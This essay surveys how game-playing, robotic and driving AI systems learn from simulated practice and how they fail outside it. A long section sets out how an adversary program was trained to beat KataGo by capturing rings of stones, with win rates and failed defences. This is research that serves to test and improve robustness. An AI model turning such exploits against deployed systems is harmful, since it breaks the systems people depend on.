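Human grandmasters started playing No-castling chess without first playing thousands of careers' worth of practice games. Tomašev and colleagues report that Luke McShane and Gawain Jones played the first grandmaster match under this rule in London in December 2019. In a tournament in Chennai a month later, 89% of games had a winner. Neither event measured how much strength the players lost by leaving familiar positions. The high share of decisive games could mean that the variant is more exciting, that the players made more mistakes, or both.

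Chess960 shuffles the pieces behind the pawns into one of 960 arrangements, so memorised openings are of little use. The pieces still move as usual, and players can use what they know about tactics and endgames. A change like Pawn-sideways would affect people more deeply. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion who worked on the DeepMind study, found some of its patterns "alien". Players of ordinary chess learn to attack pawns that are hard to defend, but in this variant a weak pawn can move sideways out of danger.

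*HackAtari* (2024) introduced altered versions of Atari games, some easier than the originals. In *Kangaroo* and *Donkey Kong*, for instance, removing the enemies or barrels lets a person walk safely to the end of the level. Agents trained on the original games with PPO, the algorithm behind OpenAI Five, had not learned to do this, because it had never earned them a reward.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) tested people and several kinds of agent on 15 altered games. People generally adapted easily to the simpler versions, while the agents' scores fell. Human scores also dropped in *Ms. Pac-Man*, but less than the agents' did. Agents that worked with lists of objects instead of raw images generally coped better, though they still lost a notable amount of skill.

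The researchers picked altered games that most agents played worse than the originals and expected people to play them at least as well, so the results don't show how often agents fail after a typical change. People also learn while they play, which a network can't do if its weights stay fixed during the test. The agents failed because they couldn't apply their old experience to a slightly different game, even when the change made it easier, not because the new games were too hard to learn. *HackAtari* reports that PPO agents trained directly on one altered game played it about as well as agents trained on the original played theirs.

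### Agents built on language models

Some newer agents use language models, which have already learned from large amounts of text and can put a game's rules into words. *Cogito, Ergo Ludo* (2025) describes an agent that learns to play through reasoning and planning. After training on *Minesweeper*, it scored 53.5, compared with 25.8 for an untrained version that had been told the rules. It scored 50.4 on layouts it had not trained on, keeping nearly all of its gain. This was an easier test than altered chess because the rules stayed the same. The paper also reports that the agent successfully transferred to a different game without retraining.

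*Learn2Play Bench* (2026) measured how quickly language-model agents improved over ten rounds of unfamiliar games. In one condition, the agent played the same instance of a game every round. In the other, the visible details changed each round but the rules stayed the same. An agent that had learned the rules should have improved almost as quickly in both conditions, but one that had only memorised successful actions should have struggled when the details changed.

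When the details changed, improvement slowed relatively little for Anthropic's Opus 5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, while Anthropic's Sonnet 5 and Google's Gemini Flash models improved much more slowly. In one game, Opus 5 worked out a rule about what earlier bosses preferred and applied it to new ones, while Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash tested each new boss's preferences from scratch. Some agents also went wrong because they remembered what had worked but not why.

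## Superhuman Go programs that lose to unusual play

KataGo handles different board sizes and scoring rules because it trained on them. But even on a standard board under standard rules, it can lose to an opponent that plays Go badly but steers the game into positions that were rare in KataGo's training.

### Training a program to beat KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, searched for such positions by training a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. They targeted the strongest KataGo network of mid-2022, which had played about 57 million games against itself, equal to the combined career totals of 940 to 5,700 Go professionals. Training that network took at least 43 GPU-years, about thirty times as much as training the version that beat ELF OpenGo.

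The adversary started with random weights and a small network, and learned in much the same way as KataGo. The main difference was that it played against a copy of KataGo that did not learn from its losses. The adversary trained only on its own moves, and when it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run that network on any position, but the attack did not use its weights.

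The adversary would have lost every game against the full KataGo, so it first trained against a weak early version that did no search. Whenever it won more than half its games, it moved on to a stronger version. Later, the researchers let KataGo search more and more.

The first adversary won because KataGo ended games too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass. Playing without search, KataGo passed while the adversary still had stones in KataGo's territory. Human players would normally agree to remove those stones and KataGo would win, but it lost under the computer rules it had trained on. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing until the result was settled, and trained another adversary.

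The second adversary found a much more serious weakness. It played about a million games, less than 2% of KataGo's total, but used 14% as much compute because KataGo searched deeply in the later games. With 600 simulations a move of its own, it also beat the original network, without the passing restriction:

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
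| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that this network is stronger than any human player once it runs more than about 128 simulations a move. Running ten million would take over an hour a move on a good home computer. Fifty games is a small sample, so the adversary's true win rate against KataGo at ten million simulations could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%, but running more simulations clearly couldn't solve the problem.

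Ordinary players can beat the adversary. One of the researchers, a Go novice, won two games against it by 36.5 and 65.5 points. In over 2,300 games on the Go server KGS, the adversary earned a rank of about 17 kyu, a novice level. It may have played slightly below its potential there because it predicted people's replies as if they were KataGo. The adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, yet novices beat the adversary, as in rock-paper-scissors.

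### How the adversary captures a ring of stones

Go players take turns placing stones on the points of a grid. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures an opposing group by filling the last empty point next to it. The adversary's method has three steps:

1. It places a small group of stones that looks lost, and KataGo surrounds it. KataGo's surrounding stones join up into a closed ring.
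2. It slowly surrounds the ring from the outside.
3. It fills the last empty points beside the ring and captures the whole thing, which is usually enough to win the game.

KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside it, which has few empty points left and no way to escape. In one game that Wang and colleagues analysed, KataGo estimated its chances of winning at above 90% before the tenth move. The adversary started building the inner group on move 20 and began its encirclement on move 74. KataGo could have rescued the ring at any time before move 189, with moves that a player with only a few months' experience might find. In such games, its estimated chance of winning usually stays above 99% until shortly before the ring is captured, often until the last move.

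To check that the ring itself causes the error, the researchers made pairs of positions that differed only in the colour of one or two stones. This difference broke the ring without changing who was winning, which stones were safe or what the best move was. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently.

More search helps. A Go expert on the team took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 simulations a move and identified its last chance to win in each. With 500,000 simulations, KataGo found a winning move in eight of the ten. But an adversary trained against deeper search learned to set traps that took longer to close. In five positions from later games, KataGo still chose a losing move after a billion simulations.

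### A person learns the method

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and used its method himself, without a computer's help during play. He won 14 of 15 games against an independently run version of KataGo, at that time the strongest program available on KGS. He also won after giving it three, five and nine free moves at the start, although a professional with nine free moves would almost certainly beat any opponent.

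Pelrine's wins show that the adversary doesn't need to calculate further than KataGo to beat it. Finding the weakness was the hard part. Players had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness until a program played a million games looking for a way to win.

Other Go programs make the same mistake. Without any further training, the adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, both at settings that should be superhuman. Tony Wang said in an online discussion that those wins also came from capturing rings. The rates are low partly because the adversary still used KataGo's network to predict its opponents' moves. People, who can adjust to a new opponent, have had more success. Pelrine beat Leela Zero running 100,000 simulations a move, and other players have used the method against ELF OpenGo, Sai and FineArt.

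AlphaZero also has a weakness, though perhaps a different one. Wang and colleagues cite another team's attack on a copy of AlphaZero trained with DeepMind's original code. The attacking program won 90% of its games when AlphaZero did no search and 65% when AlphaZero ran 800 simulations a move. Wang and colleagues estimate that AlphaZero's strength with 800 simulations is between that of the world's top 300 players and slightly superhuman.

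### Three attempts to fix the problem

KataGo's developer, David Wu, began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022. At first 0.08% of its self-play games started from these positions, and the share later rose to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary soon stopped winning. But after Wang and colleagues trained it further against a KataGo network from May 2023, it won 47% of games at 4,096 simulations a move, still by capturing rings.

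Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked later KataGo networks and tried two other defences. For each program, the table shows the adversary trained to beat it that held up best against deep search:

| Program under attack | Defence | Win rate at 4,096 simulations | Win rate at 65,536 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | A year of training on ring positions | 65% | 27% |
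| KataGo, May 2024 | The same, plus positions from newer attacks | 75% | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Alternating attack and defence | 59% | 42% |
| New program | A different type of network | – | 78% |

A different adversary attacked each network in the first two rows, so they don't show that KataGo became easier to beat between December and May. The adversary trained against the May network also did better against the December network at 65,536 simulations, winning 35% of games. When Wu added positions from the December attack to KataGo's training, the December adversary's win rate fell from 65% to 3%. A new adversary, built from an older one with less than a GPU-year of further training, then won most of its games, mainly using a larger, longer ring. Tseng and colleagues stopped training it while it was still improving.

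They also found an attack that needs no ring. The December network would give away two stones as if it could then capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions made the recapture illegal. KataGo had trained under that rule, and its network receives a list of the moves the rule forbids. The attack won 91% of games at 512 simulations a move but worked less well against deeper search.

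For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the latest adversary in 18% of its games, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this nine times. With moderate search, each new KataGo soon won over 95% of games against the adversary it had trained on. Each new adversary varied the size or position of the ring, or the shape of the stones inside it. KataGo's training on earlier versions didn't protect it from the next, although a person who can handle one of these variations can handle the others.

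This defence did make KataGo harder to attack. A new adversary that had never played the intermediate versions won 81% of games at 512 simulations, but only 4% at 4,096, according to the project's page *Iterated adversarial training*. Attacking also took much more computation than defending, with 14 GPU-years spent training the adversaries across the nine rounds and less than one spent training KataGo.

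The third defence tested Wu's idea that because KataGo's network works mainly patch by patch, it may have learned a local method of judging whether a group is safe, which fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a new program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can compare distant parts of the board directly. It reached roughly the level of the best humans and won two of three games against professionals. An adversary trained to beat it still won 78% of games by capturing rings, though the adversary's total training was nearly five times the program's own. Even the original adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of games against the new program at 512 simulations. Patch-based networks therefore can't be the whole cause, though a deeper transformer might do better.

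In May 2024 KataGo's developers also began releasing stronger networks with a larger design, which Tseng and colleagues did not test.

### Why self-play leaves gaps

These rings rarely appear in KataGo's self-play because neither side has a reason to attack one. The attacker must give up a large part of the board to set the trap, which works only if the opponent fails to respond. Both sides use the same network, so if it wrongly rates the ring as safe, it also predicts no gain from attacking. The ring survives, its owner often wins, and training reinforces the mistake.

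Random exploration is unlikely to break this pattern. Suppose the trap takes ten moves, each of which KataGo would choose 10% of the time. It would complete the sequence about once in ten billion attempts, so even with several chances in each of its 57 million games, it would probably never do so. AlphaStar's designers had the same problem with strategies that lose unless every step is in place, and they used exploiters to look for them. Wang and colleagues suggest that training against a similarly varied group of opponents might make Go programs more robust, though it would take more computation, but they did not test this.

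The adversary avoided the pattern because it had its own network and its opponent didn't adapt to it. Against weaker versions of KataGo, it first learned to capture large groups that were short of empty points, and only some of those groups were rings. It later came to rely on capturing rings, and it won consistently against KataGo with search only near the end of training.

More self-play can make a program easier to trap. Tseng and colleagues tested their transformer and a small patch-based network at several stages of training. As each got better at ordinary Go, it lost more often to the original adversary. Both training runs were far shorter than KataGo's, so the trend may not continue. But an early KataGo network escaped some of the traps that caught later ones. When it was far ahead, it made more unnecessary defensive moves than a stronger player would, and some of those moves happened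 to save the ring.

Rarity explains how the mistake survived millions of games, but it doesn't explain why training on rings helped so little against new ones.

### Strong play without a general rule

KataGo's average play is still superhuman, even though its worst play is worse than a beginner's. Tseng and colleagues estimate that the May 2024 network has an Elo rating of 3,967 with 64 simulations a move, while the highest rating any human had reached was 3,877. The estimate compares KataGo with people indirectly, through a chain of other programs, but with thousands of simulations a move its lead is too large for this to matter much.

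It is less obvious that KataGo lacks a general grasp of the game, but its mistakes are good evidence that it does. Losing alone doesn't prove this, because human champions have blind spots too. A champion who could never learn from a loss might also fail against an opponent that had practised on them for a million games, though nobody can run that experiment. A beginner who knows how capturing works can apply the rule to a ring without having seen one. KataGo's simulator applied that rule correctly in all 57 million games, yet its network still misjudged rings, and after training on some rings it misjudged others. At least for the safety of groups, the network seems to have learned a method that works on the shapes common in self-play.

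KataGo's other knowledge isn't necessarily as narrow. Nearly all the attacks that work against deep search exploit rings of stones, and the passing and two-stone attacks are much less effective when KataGo searches further. More training might also fix the weakness eventually, since each defence made attacks require more compute or succeed less reliably. Tseng and colleagues think training against a large enough collection of attacks might be sufficient, but finding each new attack took far more compute than defending against it.

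Anyone who calls KataGo superhuman therefore has to specify whether its opponents know about the trap. The same applies to programs that people have attacked less thoroughly. OpenAI Five lost 42 games to the public in four days, and at least one team beat it more than once.

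## Learning where the simulator is inexact or missing

KataGo had gaps in its play even though its simulator was exact. A program that learns to handle objects or drive a car practises in a simulator that is only roughly right, so it can also learn to rely on the simulator's mistakes and then fail in the real world.

Researchers have moved away from exact simulators in stages. MuZero planned its moves without being given the rules of the game, and EfficientZero learned Atari games from about two hours of play. A robot hand, a racing drone and a self-driving system trained in simulators that only approximated the real world. Dreamer 4 learned its simulator from recordings of people playing Minecraft.

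### MuZero's model of the game

AlphaZero needed an exact simulator to look ahead. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced the simulator in the search with a network that learned to predict the consequences of moves. DeepMind called the resulting program MuZero. Its network has three parts:

*s*⁰ = *h*(*o*)

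(*r*ᵏ, *s*ᵏ) = *g*(*s*ᵏ⁻¹, *a*ᵏ)

(**p**ᵏ, *v*ᵏ) = *f*(*s*ᵏ)

The first part, *h*, turns the current board or screen, *o*, into a block of numbers, *s*⁰. To simulate a move *a*¹, MuZero feeds *s*⁰ and the move into the second part, *g*, which returns a new block, *s*¹, and a predicted reward, *r*¹. The third part, *f*, produces a policy and a value from each block, as AlphaZero's network does from each position. The search looks further ahead by applying *g* again.

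Training doesn't require *s*¹ to describe a board. The program takes a position from a recorded game, feeds in the next five moves that MuZero played, and compares the predictions after each move with the reward, the search's visit percentages at that point and the eventual result. The numbers in *s*¹ only need to contain information that helps with those predictions, so the model can ignore details that don't affect play, such as the scenery in an Atari game.

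MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and was slightly stronger in Go. It also played Go as well as a program that searched with the exact rules when both had ten seconds a move. That is about a hundred times longer than MuZero's searches in training.

MuZero lacked an exact simulator only when it was looking ahead. It still practised in the real games, which supplied the legal moves in the current position, the true result of each move it played, and the winner. It used a thousand TPUs to generate its board games. MuZero therefore shows that a program can learn to plan without the rules, but not that it can learn without a great deal of practice in the real game.

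MuZero's model was less reliable in Atari games. Its scores improved as it searched with more simulations per move, up to about 100, then fell slightly. Schrittwieser and colleagues suspected that the model's errors caused this. Each prediction starts from the previous one, so errors build up. If every step had a 99% chance of being right, five steps in a row would all be right 95% of the time, but a hundred steps only 37%.

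MuZero outscored human testers in 51 of 57 Atari games but scored zero in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the testers averaged 4,753. The player must pass a long series of obstacles before earning any points, so MuZero's model probably had no rewards to learn from.

### Two hours of Atari

Researchers usually count Atari experience in frames, at 60 a second, and compare scores with a human tester's:

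(program's score − random player's score) / (human's score − random player's score)

In *Ms. Pac-Man*, a random player scored 307, the human 6,952 and MuZero 243,401, which works out at 3,659%. The table gives the median across games and includes DQN, the first deep learning system to master Atari games:

| Program | Frames per game | Playing time | Median score | Games tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
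| MuZero | 20 billion | 10.6 years | 2,041% | 57 |
| MuZero Reanalyze | 200 million | 39 days | 731% | 57 |
| DQN | 200 million | 39 days | 96% | 26 |
| EfficientZero | 400,000 | 1.9 hours | 116% | 26 |

MuZero Reanalyze needed less new experience because it went back to old games and searched their positions again with its latest network. The recorded moves and rewards stayed the same, but the new searches gave better estimates of what it should have played. This let it train on each position about twice, whereas the standard version used about a tenth of its positions.

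*Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) presents EfficientZero, which trained on a five-hundredth as much experience as DQN. Its median score was higher than DQN's, but its mean was a little lower, at 190% compared with 220%. This reduction in experience is far larger than in Go, where KataGo needed a quarter as many games as ELF OpenGo.

EfficientZero still does not learn as quickly as a person. It beat the human score in only 14 of the 26 games, and that score comes from testers, not champions. Its two hours of play included about 100,000 decisions, each lasting four frames. In the experiment by Tsividis and colleagues, people generally finished their games within 1,000 actions, though those games were simpler.

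### Randomised physics for a robot hand

Practice on a real robot is slow and wears the machine out, so developers often train the robot's network in a simulator and then transfer it to the robot. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) did this at OpenAI with a five-fingered hand in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*. A standard solving program worked out which faces to turn, so the network only had to learn to turn the top face by 90 degrees or flip the cube to bring another face to the top. The network earned 5 points for each completed step and lost 20 for dropping the cube.

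The network got about 13,000 years of simulated practice over several months, using the same learning algorithm and training software as OpenAI Five. The simulator couldn't reproduce exactly how the pieces of a real cube rub, bend and catch, so the team varied the friction, cube size, gravity and many other settings. A network that works in thousands of different simulations is more likely to work in the real world, even if none of them matches it.

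Too much variation at the start would make the task impossible to learn, so training began in a single simulator with settings based on measurements of the real hand. The program then widened the range of each setting automatically, regularly testing the network at one end of the range. If gravity varied between 9.5 and 10.1 m/s², for example, the program might test the network at 10.1. It would raise that limit to 10.2 if the network did well and lower it to 10.0 if the network did badly. By the end of training, gravity varied from 6 to 14 m/s² and the width of the cube from 4.9 to 6.6 cm.

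The team recorded the real hand's movements to calibrate its simulated joints but trained the networks only on simulated data. A second network estimated the position of the cube from three cameras. When it was trained without varied lighting, colours and camera angles, its estimate of the cube's orientation was off by 4 degrees in simulation and 129 degrees on real images. Adding that variation raised the error in simulation slightly, to 6.5 degrees, but reduced the error on real images to 7.8 degrees, which made the network usable on the real hand.

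Each version of the control network then had ten attempts with the real hand. A full scramble took 43 steps, and an attempt ended after 50. In most tests, sensors inside the cube reported how far each face had turned:

| Training | How the hand tracked the faces | Average steps completed | Half the scramble | Full scramble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges chosen by hand, two weeks | Sensors | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
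| Automatic ranges, two weeks | Sensors | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, several months | Sensors | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
| The same network | Cameras | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

Two successes in ten attempts could reflect a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%. The scramble was also unusually hard, since it needed 26 quarter-turns and almost all others need fewer. Even so, 13,000 years of practice did not make the hand reliable. No person competed against it, but anyone who can solve a cube one-handed would expect to finish more than two attempts in ten.

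The hand adapted during an attempt even though its network's weights stayed fixed. In simulation, its first flip of the cube took about 5.6 seconds on average and later ones about 4. When the researchers erased the network's short-term memory, the hand slowed down again before recovering. Akkaya and colleagues also trained a small network to tell from this memory whether the cube was larger or smaller than average, with over 80% accuracy. The original network was evidently inferring the properties of the cube as the hand moved it. The real hand could still complete some steps when the team put a rubber glove on it or tied some of its fingers together.

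That adaptability came from the automatic ranges. An earlier OpenAI network, trained with hand-chosen ranges, turned a plain block an average of 18.8 times before failing. When the team retested the network, the average fell to 4.0, presumably because the hand and other equipment had changed.

### Correcting a drone's simulator with real flights

Swift, a racing drone, reached the level of human champions with far less simulated practice. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues trained it to fly through seven gates on a 75-metre lap (*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, 2023). The main training run took 50 minutes on one workstation and covered 100 million steps. If the drone chose 100 actions a second, that is about 12 days of flight.

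One reason it needed so little may be that it got feedback on every step. Most of its reward was proportional to

*d*ₜ₋₁ − *d*ₜ

where *d* is the distance to the next gate. Moving from 10 metres away to 9.8 earned a small reward immediately, so the drone did not need to finish a race to find out whether a turn had helped. Swift also practised on only one track, which was the track it would race on.

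The researchers corrected the simulator with measurements from the real drone instead of randomising the drone's physics in training. The drone flew three runs on the real track, about 50 seconds in total, while an external motion-capture system recorded its true position. The team compared the drone's real acceleration with the simulator's prediction, and the drone's estimate of its position with the recorded one. For example, if the drone accelerated 0.5 m/s² less than predicted in the five recorded moments most like a certain turn, the corrected simulator would subtract 0.5 m/s² from the predicted acceleration in that turn. The team then trained the network for another 20 million steps with both kinds of error included in the simulation. A second round of corrections made almost no difference.

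The 50 seconds don't include the other real data used to build the simulator. Kaufmann and colleagues had already fitted its air resistance model to flight recordings, some from the race track, and its motor model to the drone's logs. Swift needed little real data for its final correction because people had already built a good simulator.

In simulated tests with realistic noise or aerodynamics, Swift completed the track, while three other methods, including one that used randomised physics, failed to finish a single lap. The comparison was uneven, because only Swift had learned from the recorded errors. When the team gave all the methods the same data on sensor errors, the others improved, but only Swift finished reliably. Measuring the simulator's errors seems to work better than randomising them when the drone, track and sensors will stay the same. Measuring them would have been harder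 for the Rubik's cube, which the team working on it couldn't model accurately.

Swift raced three human champions, who had a week to practise on the track:

| Pilot | Title | Swift's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Vanover | 2019 Drone Racing League world champion | 5 of 9 |
| Thomas Bitmatta | Two-time MultiGP world cup champion | 4 of 7 |
| Marvin Schaepper | Three-time Swiss champion | 6 of 9 |

An evenly matched racer would win at least 15 of 25 races about a fifth of the time, so these results show that Swift was about as good as the champions but don't show that it was better. Its fastest race, half a second quicker than any human's, is stronger evidence of its speed. Swift reacted in 40 milliseconds, compared with about 220 for expert pilots, and could sense its own acceleration, which a pilot on the ground cannot. But its camera took only a quarter as many pictures a second as theirs.

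Eight of Swift's ten losses involved a collision, four of them with the other drone. Swift couldn't take its opponent into account, so it flew just as aggressively when it was far ahead. A human pilot could slow down to protect a lead, keep flying after a crash if the drone still worked, and adapt to a change in lighting. Swift had not trained for crashes, and its vision system could fail when the lighting changed.

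### Robot table tennis in 2026

By 2026 a robot could also compete with skilled people at table tennis. Sony's robot arm, Ace, learned through reinforcement learning and played by the official rules. SlashGear's *Sony's AI Robot Took On Human Table Tennis Pros* gives its results from April 2025, which Sony published in *Nature* a year later. Ace beat three of five elite amateurs, winning 7 of 13 games, and lost to both professionals it played, winning 1 of 7 games.

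Ace has apparently improved since then. Sony says the robot beat three of four new opponents in December 2025, including one of two professionals. Onmanorama's *Robot 'Ace' outplays humans, defeats top table tennis players* (2026) reports that Sony also claims Ace beat professionals in March 2026. The *Nature* study did not include these later matches.

The amateurs had each played for more than ten years and trained about 20 hours a week, according to Live Science's *Watch an AI-powered table tennis robot beat elite players*. Ten years at that rate is about 10,400 hours, close to the total for a chess master.

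Sony tried to keep the contest fair by limiting Ace's speed and reach to those of a skilled athlete. But Ace had a more complete view than any human player has. The Los Angeles Times' *A robot is beating human pros at table tennis* (2026) describes nine cameras around the court and a system that measured the ball's spin by following its logo.

Humanoid robots also relied on external cameras to see the ball. At an event in Beijing in August 2026, one exchanged rallies with the Olympic table tennis champion Ding Ning, though this was a demonstration and doesn't show that the robot could win a match. Global Times' *Chinese robot rallies with Olympic champion Ding Ning* (2026) reports that the robots in the competition had no cameras of their own and used ten motion-capture cameras around the table. These gave the robots something like the exact positions that a game simulator provides, which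 a robot elsewhere would have to estimate for itself.

### Self-driving cars that practise among copies

Learning to drive by trial and error on real roads would be too dangerous. Gigaflow, which Apple presented in 2025, learned entirely through self-play in simulated traffic, without examples of human driving. A single network controlled the vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. In a long simulated test, it averaged more than 3 million kilometres between collisions or departures from the road, according to *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026). A person driving 15,000 kilometres a year would take more than 200 years to cover that distance.

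That result measures how rarely Gigaflow failed in traffic made up of its own copies, which differs from real traffic in several ways. Gigaflow trained only on artificial maps (*TerraZero*, 2026). Everyone on its roads, including pedestrians, moved according to the same simplified equations for a vehicle's steering and acceleration (*SHRED*, 2026). The network also received exact information about its surroundings that a car's own sensors could hardly supply (*Pictura*, 2026).

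Human drivers may be the hardest part to simulate. Suppose two cars meet on a street with room for only one. In self-play, copies of the network might settle on a rule that the car heading north always goes first. The rule would work every time in simulation, because every driver would follow it, but a human driver wouldn't know it. *SPACeR* (2025) calls this kind of divergence from human behaviour one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads. Its method rewards the network for driving in ways that are likely under a model of human drivers, much as AlphaStar's penalty kept it close to human play.

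Other researchers have reduced the remaining differences between simulated and real driving, though the cars still practise in a simulator. In SHRED, vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians move differently and have different goals. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) trains the network on camera-like images instead of lists of positions.

Gigaflow's result has also been hard to match. A team that hopes to use self-play for cars in Tartu, Estonia, tried to reproduce it with other software, and its networks performed worse. The team had made major changes to the training, so this doesn't cast much doubt on the original result, but it suggests that the method depends on details that are hard to get right.

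### Learning a simulator from recordings

Many tasks have no simulator, but people have recorded themselves doing them. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) turned such recordings into a simulator for Minecraft, a video game in which players dig up materials and build with them. Their program, Dreamer 4, had to find a diamond, which takes experienced players about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

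Dreamer 4 learned from 2,541 hours of play that paid players had recorded, in three stages:

1. A network called a world model learned to predict the next video frames from the previous frames and the player's actions.
2. The program learned to imitate the players' actions, and to recognise when they had completed a task such as making a pickaxe.
3. It practised inside the world model. Starting from a moment in a recording, it chose an action, the world model generated what would happen next, and the program earned a reward if it appeared to have completed the task.

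Dreamer 4 first played the real game when the researchers tested it. In 1,000 one-hour games, each in a new world, it made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% and an iron one in 29%, but found diamonds in only 0.7%. Practice inside the world model improved on imitation alone most for the hardest items.

Earlier programs had found diamonds by practising in the real game. Dreamer 3, from *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), was the first to do so from scratch without human examples. Another program, OpenAI's VPT, started with recordings and online videos:

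| Program | Human play it learned from | Its own play in the real game | Found diamonds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPT, imitation only | 272,500 hours | None | No |
| VPT with reinforcement learning | 272,500 hours | 194,000 hours | Yes |
| Dreamer 3 | None | 1,400 hours | Yes |
| Dreamer 4 | 2,541 hours | None | Yes, in 0.7% of games |

Dreamer 3 played for 1,400 hours, far fewer than the 10,000 or so that a chess master practices, but finding a diamond is much easier than mastering chess. Dreamer 3 also had simplified crafting commands, while VPT and Dreamer 4 had to use the mouse and keyboard as a person does.

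To test the accuracy of Dreamer 4's world model, a person tried 16 tasks inside it, such as building a wall or rowing a boat. The person succeeded at 14, compared with 5 in the best earlier model, which tended to add large structures the player had not built. But Dreamer 4's model uses only the last 9.6 seconds of play, so a place out of view for longer can look different when the player returns. Items in the player's inventory were also sometimes unclear or changed over time. An agent could learn from such an error that it had the materials for a pickaxe when it did not. The tests don't show how often this happened or how much it contributed to the agent's low success rate.

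A world model can also predict success more often than the real game would allow, and a program that practises in it may then learn plans that don't work. Hafner and colleagues trained the part of their program that imitates people mostly on clips in which the players completed a task. Training the world model mostly on those clips too might have caused this problem, so they trained its predictions on an ordinary sample of the recordings. During practice, they also penalised the program for moving too far from what the human players had done, which kept it closer to situations the model had been trained on.

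When the world model was trained on all the video but only 100 hours of mouse and keyboard actions, it predicted the effects of actions nearly as well as a model that had all 2,541 hours of actions. This could be useful in robotics, where ordinary video is much easier to collect than recordings of a robot's movements. Hafner and colleagues also trained a world model on robot recordings, and a person could use it to make a simulated robot pick up objects and turn over a bowl. This tested how realistic the predictions looked, but not whether a robot trained on them could handle real objects.

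## What these systems show about data-hungry learners

Some people find it reassuring that deep learning needs so much practice. Their argument runs like this:

1. Deep learning systems need far more experience than people do to learn a skill.
2. A system that needs so much experience can't become highly competent at important tasks.
3. So deep learning systems are not dangerous.

AlphaZero and OpenAI Five each practised for the equivalent of hundreds or thousands of human careers, and both beat the strongest opponents they met. Needing thousands of times more experience than a person therefore doesn't necessarily prevent a system from becoming highly competent, or even better than that person.

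A sceptic could fairly answer that chess and Dota 2 are not important tasks. Still, a system that needs a great deal of experience probably can't master a task without it. That doesn't show that such systems are harmless in general. Whether a system can get enough experience has to be checked for each task, and the answer can change when practice becomes easier to get or learning becomes more efficient.

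### Whether the practice is affordable

A rough test has two conditions. The first is about money:

experience needed × cost per unit of experience ≤ budget

The second condition is that the simulator's errors are small enough for the skill to still work in the real task. Practising on the real task meets this condition automatically, but each hour of practice usually costs much more.

Suppose a household robot needed as much practice as OpenAI Five, and had to get it in real time. It would take 45,000 robots a year of continuous work, or 4,500 robots ten years. The prices below are invented, and the robot's price includes repairs and supervision:

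| Learner | Practice needed | Cost per year of practice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program in a simulator | 45,000 years | $500 | $22.5 million |
| Robots | 45,000 years | $20,000 | $900 million |
| Robots that learn as efficiently as Rerun | 9,000 years | $20,000 | $180 million |
| Robot that learns as efficiently as a Dota 2 professional | 2 years | $20,000 | $40,000 |

Only the program in the simulator and the robot that learns like a person are affordable on a budget of $100 million, but all four are affordable on $1 billion. Data hunger thus protects against a system learning a skill only while the practice costs more than the skill is worth.

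Even a large amount of simulated practice can transfer poorly if the simulator doesn't match the real world closely enough. OpenAI's robot hand had 13,000 years of simulated practice and solved a fully scrambled Rubik's Cube in two of ten attempts. The Swift racing drone matched human champions after about 12 days of practice in a simulator corrected with data from real flights.

### What made Go easy

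In 2017 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy listed the features of Go that had made it easy for AlphaGo. *AlphaGo Zero Is Not A Sign of Imminent Human-Level AI* (2018) has a similar list, and argues that Go is hard only within the simplest category of AI problems. Both lists were meant to discourage people from extrapolating. Later systems have since done without several of the features:

| Feature of Go | Later system that coped without it |
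|---|---|
| Nothing changes while the player thinks | OpenAI Five, AlphaStar |
| The player sees everything | OpenAI Five, AlphaStar, Ataraxos |
| The same move always has the same effect | Swift |
| Moves come from a fixed list | Swift |
| The program knows the rules | MuZero, when planning |
| Play divides into separate games | None |
| Practice is cheap to simulate | Dreamer 4, with very limited success |
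| Results are easy to score | None |

(The 2018 list also calls Go "single-agent", which is odd for a game with two players.)

Some of the features that seemed to make Go a special case in 2017 mattered less than expected. Hidden information and continuous movement made learning harder but didn't prevent it. Fast simulation and clear scoring have held up much better as requirements, so the lists of Go's special features still describe a real limit, though a narrower one than they suggested.

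OpenAI and its co-founder Greg Brockman were more optimistic, holding that simulated practice works if there is enough of it. OpenAI Five's success with an existing algorithm is good evidence for this. But the amount needed can be very large, even with an exact simulator. OpenAI Five had not mastered 25 heroes after several weeks of training, and KataGo still misjudged rings of stones after 57 million games. OpenAI conceded that experience on this scale may be impractical where there is no simulator.

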